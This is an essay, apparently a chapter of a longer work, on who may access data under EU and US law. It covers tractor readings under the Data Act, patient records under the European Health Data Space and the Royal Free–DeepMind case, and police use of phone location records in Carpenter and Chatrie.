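### Access in return for helping to generate the data

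Before the Act, the maker of a connected product usually decided who saw its readings, because the maker controlled the server. European Union legislators noted that makers had this control "despite having no legal right to those data". They chose to spread rights of access rather than make one party the owner, reasoning that at least two parties generate the data, the product's designer and its user. They thought the user should have the data too, because the user bears the risks and enjoys the benefits of using the product.

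The maker must give the farmer the readings free of charge, at the same quality as its own copy and, where relevant and feasible, in real time. For products that reach the market after 12 September 2026, makers must build this access into the design. The farmer's right covers raw readings and readings that the maker has processed enough to make them understandable. It does not cover what the maker's software infers from them, such as a forecast that the gearbox will fail within a month, because the maker put extra work into producing those inferences. The maker may use non-personal readings only under a contract with the farmer, even though it designed the sensors.

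These rules are based on the principle of contribution, but it only partly explains who benefits. The Act defines the user as someone who owns, rents or leases the product or receives services connected with it. A hired driver who spends twelve hours a day in a tractor generates more data than a farmer who never sits in it, yet the driver has no right of access under the Data Act, only the GDPR's rights over personal data. Access therefore depends more on a financial stake in the product than on the work of producing the data. The Act also exempts most products made by small firms, so a farmer who buys a tractor from a ten-person workshop usually has no right of access either, despite contributing just as much data.

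The farmer may not use the readings to develop a competing tractor, and the maker may not use non-personal readings to learn about the farm's finances or production in a way that weakens the farmer's commercial position. Legislators had in mind a company that uses its knowledge of a farm's performance when negotiating to buy the crop. This resembles van den Hoven's informational injustice, although maintenance and crop sales both belong to commerce and the victim may be a company. Unequal bargaining power, another of van den Hoven's reasons, explains the rule without relying on a boundary between spheres.

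### Repairers, rivals and the price of access

The farmer can also tell the maker to send the readings to a third party, such as the mechanic. The mechanic may use them only for the purposes agreed with the farmer and must delete them once they are no longer needed for the work, though the farmer may agree to let the mechanic keep non-personal data. This is purpose limitation with the user in place of the data subject. A rival manufacturer may use the readings to offer repairs or a new kind of product, but not to build a competing tractor.

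The farmer is free to choose who receives the data, but the mechanic can get it only from the maker. The Act therefore requires the maker to supply it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A maker with its own repair business may not give that business better terms than it gives comparable independent garages. If a garage suspects discrimination, the maker must provide evidence that there was none.

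The maker may charge the recipient reasonable compensation, which can reflect the cost of formatting, storing and sending the data, the maker's investment in collecting them, and a margin. Legislators insisted that this is not payment for the data themselves, and added that the user's part in generating them could reduce the price. If the recipient is a small or medium-sized enterprise or a non-profit research organisation, and is not linked to a larger company, the maker may charge no more than the cost of making the data available.

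Suppose the maker spends €200 on sensors and data collection for one tractor, then €40 a year to format and send its readings. It might reasonably charge a national chain of dealers €70, which includes a margin and part of the €200. A village garage would pay at most €40, and the farmer would pay nothing.

These rules express a principle of fair exchange, in which the law corrects a price that one seller could otherwise dictate. Legislators capped the price for smaller firms partly because of their limited means, but they also used size as a rough sign of weak bargaining power. The cap doesn't follow need, because a very profitable garage with a hundred employees gets the same protection as one that is nearly bankrupt. Unlike a small British lender, a garage gets full data without having contributed any.

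### Gatekeepers and dominance

A few very large technology companies cannot be the third party that receives the data. The European Commission designates these "gatekeepers", which include Alphabet and Amazon, under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, because many other businesses depend on their platforms. The farmer cannot have the maker send the tractor's readings to a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper may not pay the farmer to pass on readings obtained under the Data Act, or accept them for free. The mechanic may not give the readings to a gatekeeper either, but may process them on a gatekeeper's cloud service.

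European Union legislators excluded gatekeepers because these firms already have an unrivalled ability to acquire data, and because including them would probably leave smaller firms with less of the benefit. This reasoning is close to Walzer's objection to dominance, since success in online search or shopping should not automatically bring success in farm machinery. Critics of technology companies' influence in medicine have a similar worry. The rule could not have come from the common default, under which a farmer who understood and liked a gatekeeper's offer could consent to it. The exclusion protects other firms and the variety of services, sometimes to the farmer's disadvantage.

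The Act's exclusion of gatekeepers is weaker than a blocked exchange. A ban on selling votes applies to every sale, whereas the Act closes only the cheap route to tractor data, which depends on the farmer's request. A gatekeeper can still obtain the data through a voluntary agreement with the maker, if the maker's contract with the farmer allows it. Ordinary competition policy could also justify the exclusion, because tractors and online search are both commercial. Walzer's theory adds more where a platform's advantage would spread beyond the market, into health care or government.

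### Emergencies, statistics and criminal investigation

Public bodies may demand data from companies when they can show an exceptional need. One case is an officially declared public emergency, such as a flood, an epidemic or a major cyberattack, if they cannot get the data in time by other means. During a flood, for example, an agency deciding where to send pumps could ask tractor makers for soil readings from the whole valley. Public bodies may request personal data only if non-personal data are not enough, and then in pseudonymised form, with names replaced by codes or something similar. Companies supply the data free of charge, but small ones may claim their costs.

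Outside emergencies, the conditions are stricter. The body must lack specific data for a task the law assigns to it, such as producing official statistics, and must have tried every other way of getting them, including buying them. It may ask only for non-personal data, and small firms don't have to comply. It generally pays the company's costs plus a reasonable margin.

The principle here is the need of the people whom the public body serves. The more urgent that need, the less the company can demand in return. It must hand over the soil readings for free during a flood, but can usually charge the state for routine work.

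The Act does not let public bodies use this power to investigate or prosecute offences, or for tax and customs administration. It lets an official demand the position logs of a thousand tractors to organise an evacuation, but not a single log to check a farmer's tax return. In Walzer's terms, this is a blocked exchange between the state's duty to protect people and its power to punish or tax them. Public bodies also may not use the data they receive for a purpose incompatible with the request, and may exchange them with one another only to complete the task that justified the request.

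Purpose limitation alone would probably stop the flood agency from passing logs to the tax office, but the tax office could still request them directly for tax collection if the Act did not explicitly exclude that purpose. The Act does not change the separate laws under which police and tax authorities obtain company data, so they can still seek the logs under those laws.

### Trade secrets and investment

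Manufacturers object that compulsory sharing punishes the firms that paid for the sensors. Detailed readings might let a competitor work out how an engine's control system operates, and a firm that expects this may invest less. The Czech technology association AAVIT supports an industry appeal that argues the rules could force companies to disclose proprietary data to competitors inside and outside Europe. It would prefer voluntary sharing. The Czech industry confederation SPCR (2026) calls for the Act to exclude trade secrets altogether, arguing that proving economic harm case by case creates uncertainty and undue burdens.

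The limits already described are meant to protect investment. Makers do not have to share their inferences, they may charge larger recipients a margin, and nobody may use the readings to build a competing product.

Under the Act, the maker identifies any data that are trade secrets and agrees on confidentiality measures with the farmer or mechanic. If they cannot agree, or the recipient breaks the agreement, the maker may withhold those data. It may refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, if it demonstrates that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the measures. The maker must give written reasons and notify the national authority, and the farmer can complain to that authority or go to court.

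This seems a good answer to the fear of a rival tractor built inside the EU, where a court can enforce the ban. It is less convincing when the data may reach a country whose courts won't protect the secret, although the Act lists this among the factors that can support a refusal to share. The makers' own remedies have a worse flaw. If the law excluded all trade secrets, a maker could label the engine readings secret and the mechanic would again be unable to get them. Purely voluntary sharing is roughly what farmers had before the Act, when legislators found that users often could not get the data they needed for repairs.

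### Who writes the contract

Fia, a legal scholar, makes a different objection to EU data law in an essay for the blog Transformative Private Law. Fia starts from the philosopher Rainer Forst's view that justice is first about whether some people rule others arbitrarily, and only then about how much each person has. On this view, people should have an equal part in deciding who does what with data before anyone shares out the benefits. Fia argues that in practice big platforms and equipment manufacturers make these decisions through standard contracts, intellectual property rights and technical locks. Fia calls this "unilateral data control".

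The essay barely discusses the Data Act, parts of which answer the essay's objection. A contract cannot disadvantage users by removing their rights of access. In contracts between businesses, an unfair term about data does not bind a firm that tried and failed to negotiate a change to it. For example, a term is presumed unfair if it stops a firm from getting a copy of data that the firm generated.

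Other provisions support Fia. The maker needs a contract to use the farmer's readings, but it drafts that contract and can present it with the purchase papers. A farmer who dislikes the clause on product development may have to look for another tractor, and legislators acknowledged that few alternatives exist where a handful of manufacturers supply a whole sector. The unfairness test covers only terms that grossly depart from good commercial practice, and it excludes the contract's main subject and the price. The maker also chooses what to record, and if it designs a sensor whose readings never leave the component, the Act gives the farmer no claim to them.

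Fia wants the people affected to deliberate together about what to turn into data, for which purposes and for whose benefit. Fia mentions data cooperatives as a possible model but concedes that grassroots projects struggle to grow. A cooperative negotiating for five thousand farmers could probably get better terms than any one of them, but it might still have little influence over which sensors the maker installs. If the objection is right, it applies equally to a bank's standard terms or a hospital's consent form, and so supports a common requirement that people help make the rules, whatever principle then governs each kind of record.

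### The proposed amendments

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus*, proposed in November 2025, would amend the Data Act along with the GDPR and several other laws. Makers could also refuse to disclose trade secrets because of the risk of a leak to countries with weaker protection. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Digital Omnibus Update*, public bodies could demand data only to respond to, mitigate or recover from a public emergency, so they would lose their separate power to request data for ordinary statistics. The Commission thought the present power was broad enough that it could cause legal ambiguity. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised the narrower version and thought the rules on state access lacked a clear purpose.

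The proposal also extends the rule against dominance to the state's own data, by letting public bodies set special conditions for gatekeepers and charge them more to reuse the data.

In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, the Czech government objected that the Council's mid-2026 draft would make the exemptions for trade secrets widely applicable and undermine the Act's main principles. Czech industry, however, thought the draft did not go far enough. A draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) would keep refusal to share data as a last resort, after technical and contractual safeguards.

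The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Parliament is due to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the two can begin only then, and the 2023 text remains in force until they produce a new law.

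## Patient records used for research and by companies

The Data Act gives the farmer a claim to the tractor's readings because the farmer paid for the tractor and helped to produce the readings. Clinicians' access to a medical record has an older basis, which is that they are treating the patient. If the driver from the crash needs an operation, the surgeon has to know about her liver, the anaesthetist about her allergies and the pharmacist about the tablets she already takes. Their access doesn't depend on what they contributed, and they should see only what the treatment requires.

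European Union law now states this rule directly. The European Health Data Space regulation, whose opening chapters appear in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), gives health professionals access to the "relevant and necessary" electronic data of people under their treatment, in whichever member state they are treated. Member states must decide which kinds of staff may see which kinds of data. The driver can hide part of her record from the staff, who will not see that she has done so. A doctor may still get access to the hidden part to protect her vital interests. She can also look up who has opened her record, and when, for at least three years afterwards.

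The rule is based on need, Walzer's principle for medicine. The need is the patient's, and the doctor reads the record on her behalf. That reason doesn't cover a researcher who wants thousands of blood tests to study liver disease and will never treat her, or a company that hopes to sell a diagnostic program. Yet both might say they are doing medical work, and the patients van den Hoven described did not mind their data helping strangers as long as the use stayed medical. The sphere of medicine is wider than one patient's treatment, and most disputes about patient records concern people who are within that sphere but aren't treating the patient.

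### Secondary use in the European Health Data Space

Secondary use is the legal term for using a record for a purpose other than the one it was made for. The same regulation creates a procedure for this, set out in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Hospitals, care homes, researchers and makers of medical devices and wellness apps must make data available. Firms with fewer than ten employees are exempt unless a member state decides otherwise.

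A software company that wants to train a program to detect early liver disease in routine blood tests can apply to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state has to designate. The company must name the people who would see the data, explain the purpose and expected benefit, describe its safeguards, and justify any request for data that are not anonymous. The body has three months to decide and can take three more. If it grants a permit, it asks the hospitals for the records, and they have three months to supply them, or six in justified cases. The body then normally has two months to give the company access. The process should therefore take no more than eight months, or fourteen if both extensions are used.

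The company never receives its own copy of the records. Its staff log in to a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where they can analyse the data but download only results that identify nobody. The data are anonymous unless the company shows that anonymous data are not enough. It then gets pseudonymised records, and only the access body or a trusted third party can turn the codes back into names. A company that tries to identify patients risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the access body can exclude it from the system for up to five years. A permit lasts for up to ten years and can be extended once. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

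The regulation lists six permitted purposes. Only public bodies may apply for three of them: protecting public health, supporting health policy and regulation, and producing official statistics. Anyone may apply for the other three, which are teaching, scientific research, and improving care. Research here includes privately funded work, product development, and the training and testing of algorithms.

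It also bans permit holders from using the data to make decisions that harm a person or a group, for instance about job offers, insurance premiums or loan terms. They may not use the data for advertising or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, legislators mentioned mortgages, so the bank that wanted to know about the driver's liver could not find out this way. The ban applies only to data obtained through the procedure, and other laws determine whether the bank may ask her about her liver on a form.

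The access body may charge fees in proportion to the cost of assessing the application and preparing the data, including the hospital's own costs. Member states may offer discounts to public bodies, university researchers and very small firms. As with tractor data, the fee is for the work of supplying the data, not for the data themselves, and none of it goes to the patients. Legislators wrote in the recitals that research should lead to new medicines at "affordable and fair prices", but the criteria for a permit do not include the price of those medicines.

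The driver's records are available for secondary use unless she opts out, which she can do at any time without giving a reason. She can later change her mind. Opting out doesn't affect permits already granted. A member state may also pass a law that lets public health bodies, or others working for them, use the records of people who have opted out, if the purpose is important enough and they cannot get the data another way in time. She won't get a letter about each project, but the access body has to publish every application, permit and refusal, along with the results that researchers report.

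None of this is in operation yet. Member states have until 26 March 2027 to name their access bodies, and secondary use begins on 26 March 2029. Genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories follow in 2031. ICT&health's October 2026 article *EHDS* reports that the European Commission has published its first three sets of detailed rules, one of which covers how hospitals and others must describe their datasets.

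The regulation is both looser and stricter than the common default. It is looser because it lets a company use records without the patient's consent, and a member state cannot block a permit by citing a national ethical rule that requires consent. The default allows this too, because a law authorises it, but without that law the company would have had to ask each patient or show that its project was compatible with treatment. The GDPR makes this easier for scientific research, which it presumes to be compatible if there are proper safeguards. The regulation is stricter because it lists forbidden purposes, which a general rule about purposes would not have done. The list resembles a set of blocked exchanges, because it stops people from using medical knowledge about someone to refuse them work, credit or insurance.

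The regulation requires much closer scrutiny of an applicant's purposes than of the applicant. An access body must check that a company has suitable expertise and adequate safeguards, but it does not consider the company's size, its other products or how many other health systems depend on it. The regulation also has no equivalent of the Data Act's exclusion of gatekeepers. A technology company with a good research proposal and some qualified medical staff could therefore get a permit. It may not need one, because the regulation does not affect access that a hospital and a company arrange by contract, as long as the contract complies with other law.

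### The Royal Free and DeepMind

A well-known British case shows how such a contract can go wrong. In November 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS hospital trust in London, began sending patient records to DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company that Google had bought in 2014. The records identified about 1.6 million patients and went back five years. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden and dangerous loss of kidney function. Most of the patients had no such injury, and few people outside the two organisations knew how much data was involved until *New Scientist* reported it in 2016.

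The trust said it did not need to ask patients because Streams was part of their direct care. It was appealing to medicine's own rule, and that argument would be reasonable for an app in daily use on the wards, since hospitals routinely use outside firms to run their software. But when the transfer began, doctors were not using Streams to treat anyone. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the health service on confidentiality, concluded that the purpose had been to test the app, and that patients would not have expected the hospital to share their records for that.

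In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. It found that the trust had not told patients enough about the testing, and it was not persuaded that a test needed 1.6 million records. The trust had to sign an undertaking to put the arrangement on a proper legal footing and commission an audit, but the regulator did not fine it. The ruling was against the trust rather than DeepMind because the trust was legally responsible for the data. The trust kept using Streams, and the law firm Linklaters, which carried out the audit, later found this use lawful.

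The regulator could rely on the 1998 Act's general requirements of fairness and of collecting no more than necessary, which also applied to shops and banks, without a special medical statute. But what was fair depended on what patients expect of a hospital, and those expectations come from medicine. Patients expect a kidney specialist, but not a software developer, to read their blood tests. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice similarly applied a general test and took the time limit from insolvency law.

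The European procedure would have been much better. DeepMind would have had to explain why it needed identifiable records, and an access body would probably have given it fewer, pseudonymised records in a closed system. Patients could have opted out, and the public would have known about the application from the start. DeepMind would still have been eligible for data, because testing an algorithm is a permitted purpose.

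Who receives the data makes almost no difference under either the ruling or the European procedure. The regulator would presumably have reached the same conclusion if a university had built Streams and the hospital had handled the records in the same way. Many critics, however, were worried that Google was getting a foothold in the health service. DeepMind had said it would not link patient data to Google accounts or services. In November 2018 it announced that the Streams team would move to Google itself. The promise could still hold after the move, but patients who had been told DeepMind was independent had some reason to feel misled.

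### Technology companies' influence over medicine

Tamar Sharon, a philosopher at Radboud University, has developed this worry most fully, building on Walzer's theory. Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024), in *Sphere transgressions*, propose adding a digital sphere to those that Walzer described. Its main good is digital products and expertise, and its distributive principle is a form of merit. On this account, Google and Apple may well deserve their success, at least at first, because they worked hard and made things that people wanted. The injustice arises when hospitals, schools and governments all want digital products, and success in making them gives the same few companies a say in how to run medicine or teaching. Digital expertise then becomes a dominant good, as money is for Walzer.

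Stevens and colleagues focus on the companies rather than on where the data goes, as van den Hoven and Nissenbaum did. They argue that privacy law can even help a company expand, because once the company has complied, nobody has an obvious ground for objecting. Radboud University's *Digital Good*, a summary of Sharon's research project, lists three risks that can remain after a company has complied. The public may get a poor return on data it helped create, the health sector may gradually change to suit the companies' interests and ways of working, and hospitals may become dependent on firms they cannot easily replace.

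Sharon also considers the influence illegitimate because companies lack expertise in the field and accountability for taking over public functions, according to Riemens's *Thinking beyond privacy*, an article based on an interview and a conference talk. A company might organise a service around efficiency where a health authority would have put accessibility first. Voters could not remove the company for that choice, as they could a minister.

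Sharon argues in *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* that the market's invasion of medicine is only part of the problem, because companies mostly defend their health projects by appeal to other values. Apple's vice-president for health said that putting a heart monitor in a watch was about "democratizing the information". Verily, the life sciences company that shares a parent with Google, stressed its skill at managing the huge datasets doctors now face. Others spoke of solving society's hardest problems. Sharon does not take these statements at face value, but she thinks that dismissing them all as disguised greed overlooks how equality, technical efficiency and the promotion of health, which are values with spheres of their own, can each distort medicine.

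Suppose a company gave a hospital a free scheduling system, took no data and made no money from it. If the system treated every appointment as a slot to fill, doctors might find it harder to spend an hour with a frightened patient. Someone who cared only about keeping the market out would have no reason to object, because the harm would come from the pursuit of efficiency and not from a sale.

The other weakness of the market reading is that it treats hospitals as victims. Stevens and colleagues say that policymakers and medical professionals often invite the companies in, because they are short of staff and expect technology to help. They conclude that the demand for this technology deserves as much scrutiny as the supply. The Royal Free, for example, signed the agreement with DeepMind, and the hospital was the one that broke the law.

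### The contact-tracing interface

Sharon's hardest case involves no transfer of patient records. In April 2020, Apple and Google announced a common interface for Covid-19 contact-tracing apps, which they released in May. Phones with such an app broadcast random codes over Bluetooth and stored the codes they received from nearby phones. Users who tested positive could choose to upload their recent codes. Every other phone regularly downloaded the uploaded codes, compared them with the codes it had stored, and warned its owner of any match. Because the comparison took place on the phone, neither the companies nor the government learned who had met whom.

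The apps were close to ideal by the common default because they collected very little data, used it for one purpose and depended on users' consent. Many privacy experts preferred this design to the alternative, in which phones send their contacts to a central government server.

Some governments wanted that alternative, because a central list would have shown epidemiologists how the virus was spreading. But iPhone apps could not use Bluetooth reliably in the background unless Apple allowed it, and the companies offered the necessary access only to apps that kept the matching on the phone and collected no location data. Germany switched to the companies' design in April. Britain tested a central system on the Isle of Wight and abandoned it in June, largely because it failed to detect most iPhones. France kept its own system despite the technical limits.

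Apple and Google had therefore settled a question of public health policy for most of Europe. Riemens reports Sharon's view that privacy acted as a smokescreen, since the companies gave up the data and in return became indispensable to the health sector in a crisis. The complaint applies even if their design was better. If a pharmaceutical firm had been able to decide how each country ran its vaccination programme, people could still have asked who gave it the authority, however good its decisions were.

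This case strongly supports Walzer's idea of dominance, but it gives weaker support to separate principles of access to information. The companies gained influence, and no rule about who may see a record would have prevented that. A legislator would have needed a different kind of rule, such as one requiring phone makers to open Bluetooth to any public health authority on request. That rule would have protected elected governments' freedom to choose, but it would also have let them collect more data about their citizens. Someone who cares about both privacy and democratic control over medicine has to decide which matters more here, and Sharon's theory does not settle that.

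### What patients gain

An obvious reply to Sharon is that patients are better off. The English and Welsh app, which had switched to the Apple and Google interface, came into use in September 2020. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it prevented between roughly 280,000 and 590,000 infections by the end of the year, depending on the method of calculation. A health minister who had refused the interface on principle would have struggled to justify that to the people who fell ill. Streams is a weaker example. An evaluation at the Royal Free in 2019 found that staff recognised more cases of kidney injury, but patients' kidneys did not recover noticeably more often.

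A defender of such projects can go further and question whether a transgression has taken place. If software is distributed by merit, a hospital that buys the best software is following the right principle. Hospitals also buy scanners from engineering companies, and hardly anyone thinks that Siemens has tyrannised radiology. Stevens and colleagues concede part of the theoretical point. They leave open whether there is a separate digital sphere or only a layer that runs through all the others, and defend the idea because it helps people notice risks.

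If that is all we can learn from spheres, they can help us spot a possible problem but can't settle whether there is one. A technology company's arrival in a hospital is a reason to look more closely, and the judgment must rest on what one then finds. This seems right for the supply of tools. A scanner maker sells a machine, and the radiologist decides what to look for. In the contact-tracing case, however, the supplier made a decision that belonged to the health authority, and the authority had no alternative supplier.

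Whether a supplier takes over a medical decision and whether it is impossible to replace are more useful tests than its size or industry. They also don't depend on accepting a digital sphere. A public authority could ask the same questions about a company that wanted to run its prisons or tax system. But someone still has to say which decisions are medical, and it is hard to do that without asking Walzer's question about what medicine is for. According to Riemens, Sharon's project also leaves open whether public sectors can work with these companies without transgression.

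### What patients accept from different recipients

European legislators assumed that the purpose of a project matters more than who carries it out. Surveys suggest that patients care about both. In 2018 the American investment firm Rock Health asked people with whom they would share their health data, and 72 per cent named their doctor while 11 per cent named a technology company. The gap is probably too wide to result only from differences in how well people understood the question. However, the question did not specify what the recipients would do with the data.

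People's views on giving companies access to patient records change when they learn what the data would be used for. In a 2016 survey by Ipsos MORI for the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research, about six in ten British adults said they would rather give commercial researchers access than lose the benefits of the research, while a quarter would not. People in the accompanying discussion groups firmly opposed use by insurers or for marketing, which are among the uses that the European Health Data Space forbids. A 2019 review by Skovgaard, Wadmann and Hoeyer of studies from across the European Union reached a similar conclusion, summarised in its subtitle as "the primacy of purpose and the common good".

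England has some evidence of what people do, which can differ from what they tell an interviewer. In 2021 the government planned, with a few weeks' notice, to collect family doctors' records in a central database for research and planning. More than a million people opted out within about a month, though the great majority did not, and the government postponed the scheme. Campaigners had warned that companies would get the data, but some of those who opted out may have objected only to the haste.

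Walzer would treat findings like these as evidence of what a medical record means to people. They support his basic point, since nearly everyone seems to put the doctor in a different category from the insurer. They support him less on commercial research, which a majority accepts but a quarter of the public rejects. Dworkin predicted this disagreement. Legislators cannot rely on a shared meaning to settle the question, so they have to choose a rule that the minority can live with, such as one with an opt-out.

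### Trappenburg's defence of the medical sphere

Trappenburg found that the principle of need survived marketisation better than professional norms did, and concludes that there is more to a sphere than distribution. That is a reason to worry about commercial partnerships even if patients approve of them and the sick are still treated first, because hospital staff might come to regard a consultation as a way of producing data. Sharon has much the same worry about the reshaping of the sector. Both worries are hard to test because the change would be gradual and nobody would be denied anything.

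Trappenburg's other argument, that officials should look at people from one angle at a time, is more relevant to the European Health Data Space. The system's designers want to combine several angles by linking health data with data on the environment, agriculture and social services, because poor housing or polluted air can make people ill. The regulation prevents most of the danger by keeping names out of the data and banning decisions against individuals, so a researcher can learn that damp flats cause asthma without a housing officer learning who has it. If legislators later relaxed the ban, her objection would apply fully.

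She also thinks that keeping injustices separate makes politics less polarised, because people can form an alliance about one sphere without agreeing about the others. Patient records are a promising subject for such an alliance. A socialist who distrusts Google and a libertarian who distrusts the state might both want the hospital to ask patients before it shares their files, even though they would disagree about who should pay for the hospital.

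### Solidarity and consent

Consent is the most familiar justification for letting people who are not treating a patient see her records. It respects her wishes and doesn't require anyone to decide what medicine is for. But it has practical drawbacks for large-scale research. Tracing 1.6 million people is expensive, some have died or moved, and those who reply may be healthier or better educated than those who don't, which can make the findings wrong for everyone else. Researchers often can't say at the outset what the data will be useful for, so a patient may not know what she has agreed to.

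Tava, in *Solidarity and Data Access*, proposes solidarity as a different ground. For Tava, people stand in solidarity when they share a goal or an idea of justice and are willing to make sacrifices for it, with some expectation that others will do the same. Striking workers, for example, each risk their jobs for something they all want. Belonging to the same nation or having the same disease may help, but it is not enough without a common aim. Tava treats solidarity as morally neutral in itself, since criminals can have it too, and values it because it makes collective action and shared risk possible.

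Applied to data, the idea supports asking what good a release would do instead of whether the owner may release anything. Tava draws on a model of data access by the economist Felix Ritchie and colleagues, under which researchers should get data if the expected benefit to society outweighs the individual's possible loss of privacy. Weighing the two is difficult. Tava suggests that the relations of solidarity within a society show which risks its members are willing to take for one another. The driver might accept a small risk to her privacy so that other people's liver disease is caught earlier, and she already benefits from treatments that doctors tested on earlier patients.

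This account of why many patients agree to research is attractive, but it is less convincing as a reason for not asking them. Tava follows earlier writers in describing solidarity as support that people give freely. If a law hands over the records of everyone who has not objected, some of them are showing solidarity, but others have never heard of the scheme, whereas the striking workers knew what they had joined. It is also unclear how anyone would measure solidarity except by asking people, which brings back something like consent at the level of the whole society. Tava only sketches the health case, mainly through the pandemic, when the common aim was unusually clear.

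Solidarity distinguishes between recipients better than consent does, because a signature is equally valid whether the recipient is a university or Google. If patients give up some privacy because they expect others to share the burden, a company that uses their records and sells the result back to their hospital at a high price has not done its part. On this view, a permit could reasonably depend on what the company offers in return, such as a capped price, a free licence for public hospitals or open publication of the software. The European Health Data Space requires companies to publish results, but beyond that its recitals only express a hope about prices. A solidarity principle would turn that hope into a condition, which would also address the poor public return that Sharon's project identified.

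The two grounds can work together if they serve different purposes. Solidarity can explain why the law may include patients in research without getting a signature each time, and the right to opt out protects those who don't share the aim. The exception for urgent public health work needs a stronger justification than solidarity, because it allows the use of records from people who have opted out. The need of others can provide that justification, much as it does when an agency demands soil readings in a flood.

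The argument for sharing patient records is stronger in countries where taxes or compulsory insurance cover everyone, because patients there already share one another's medical costs and sharing records is a modest extension of that. It is weaker where an unpaid hospital bill can damage a patient's credit, or where the government might use a health programme's files to enforce other laws. Patients there take a larger risk and have less reason to expect a benefit in return.

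## Phone location records obtained by the police

Detectives usually want a record to use against somebody, whereas a permit under the European Health Data Space does not allow its holder to use records against a patient. Often a company made the record for reasons unconnected with crime. Suppose the officer who attended the crash wants to know whether the driver had spent the afternoon in a bar. Her phone company has a rough log of where her phone was. The maker of her maps app may have a precise one, and so may a data broker, a firm that buys and resells personal data. In the United States, the officer generally needs a judge's permission to demand the log from the first two companies. No court has squarely decided whether a government agency needs that permission to buy the log from the broker.

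### The warrant and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Officers searching for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a magistrate who is not involved in the investigation. They must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and the warrant must describe what they may search. This rule is particular to criminal justice, since a doctor relying on a patient's need or a lender relying on an agreement does not have to persuade an outsider before opening a file.

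The rule applies only if the police conduct a search in the legal sense. Since the 1960s that has included any intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In the 1970s the US Supreme Court developed the third-party doctrine, under which people have no such expectation in information they voluntarily give to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) it let investigators use a customer's cheques and deposit slips, because the customer had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it applied the same reasoning to the numbers someone dials on a landline.

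The third-party doctrine is almost the reverse of van den Hoven's account of informational injustice. In his view, a customer who hands a cheque to a bank has accepted only banking uses of it. Under the doctrine, the customer can no longer object on constitutional grounds to the police reading it.

The Court first limited the doctrine for phone records in *Carpenter v. United States*. The FBI had the phone numbers of several people it suspected of robbing shops, and prosecutors asked for their location records under the Stored Communications Act. That statute requires reasonable grounds to believe that records are relevant to an investigation, which is easier to show than probable cause. Phone companies log the mast a phone connects to. The Supreme Court (2018) recorded that the government obtained 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter, covering 127 days.

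Five of the nine justices held that this was a search. Chief Justice John Roberts declined to apply the third-party doctrine because the records revealed far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and because people don't really share them. A phone produces them automatically, and modern life is hardly possible without one. He called the decision narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in force and did not settle whether the police need a warrant for less than seven days of data.

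### The robbery in Midlothian

On 20 May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had approached from the corner of a neighbouring church and seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police could not find out anything else. On 14 June they applied for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones inside a marked area at a given time.

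The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes Google's Location History service, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. More than 500 million users had switched it on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It had worked out a three-step procedure with law enforcement officials for handling these warrants.

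The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union. Google first supplied location data without names for the 19 users who had been inside the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m., half an hour either side of the robbery. The police then chose nine of them, and Google supplied those users' movements from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., outside the circle as well as inside it. Finally, the police chose three users and Google named them, including Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area immediately afterwards.

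Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude this evidence. The judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the appeals court held that no search had taken place, since Chatrie had exposed the data to Google voluntarily. The full appeals court divided seven to seven on that question and upheld the admission of the evidence in a single sentence.

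### How the justices divided

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote for five of the six, thought everything the Court said in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Google's data. Location History took an average of 720 readings a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's phone, and could show which floor of a building someone was on. Users also consulted it as a kind of diary, while few people know that the phone company's records exist.

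The government argued that two hours of movements reveal too little for obtaining them to count as a search. Kagan answered that even one trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private, and that a two-hour limit offers little protection when officers can choose the two hours from a full record of someone's movements. The government also conceded that following a phone into a private home would probably be a search. Kagan thought this concession defeated the argument, because officers can't know in advance where the phone went.

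The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. Kagan replied that Google had prompted users repeatedly, had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and had not explained how often it would record them. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something, including sending email and storing photographs. In Kagan's view, a person who does these ordinary things has not agreed to let the company pass the resulting data to the government.

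Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but on the basis of property law. Chatrie's contract with Google described the location data as his information, and he could edit it, delete it and expect Google to keep others out. Gorsuch therefore counted the data among the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects. Chatrie still owned the data he had entrusted to Google, just as a diner who gives a valet the car keys still owns the car.

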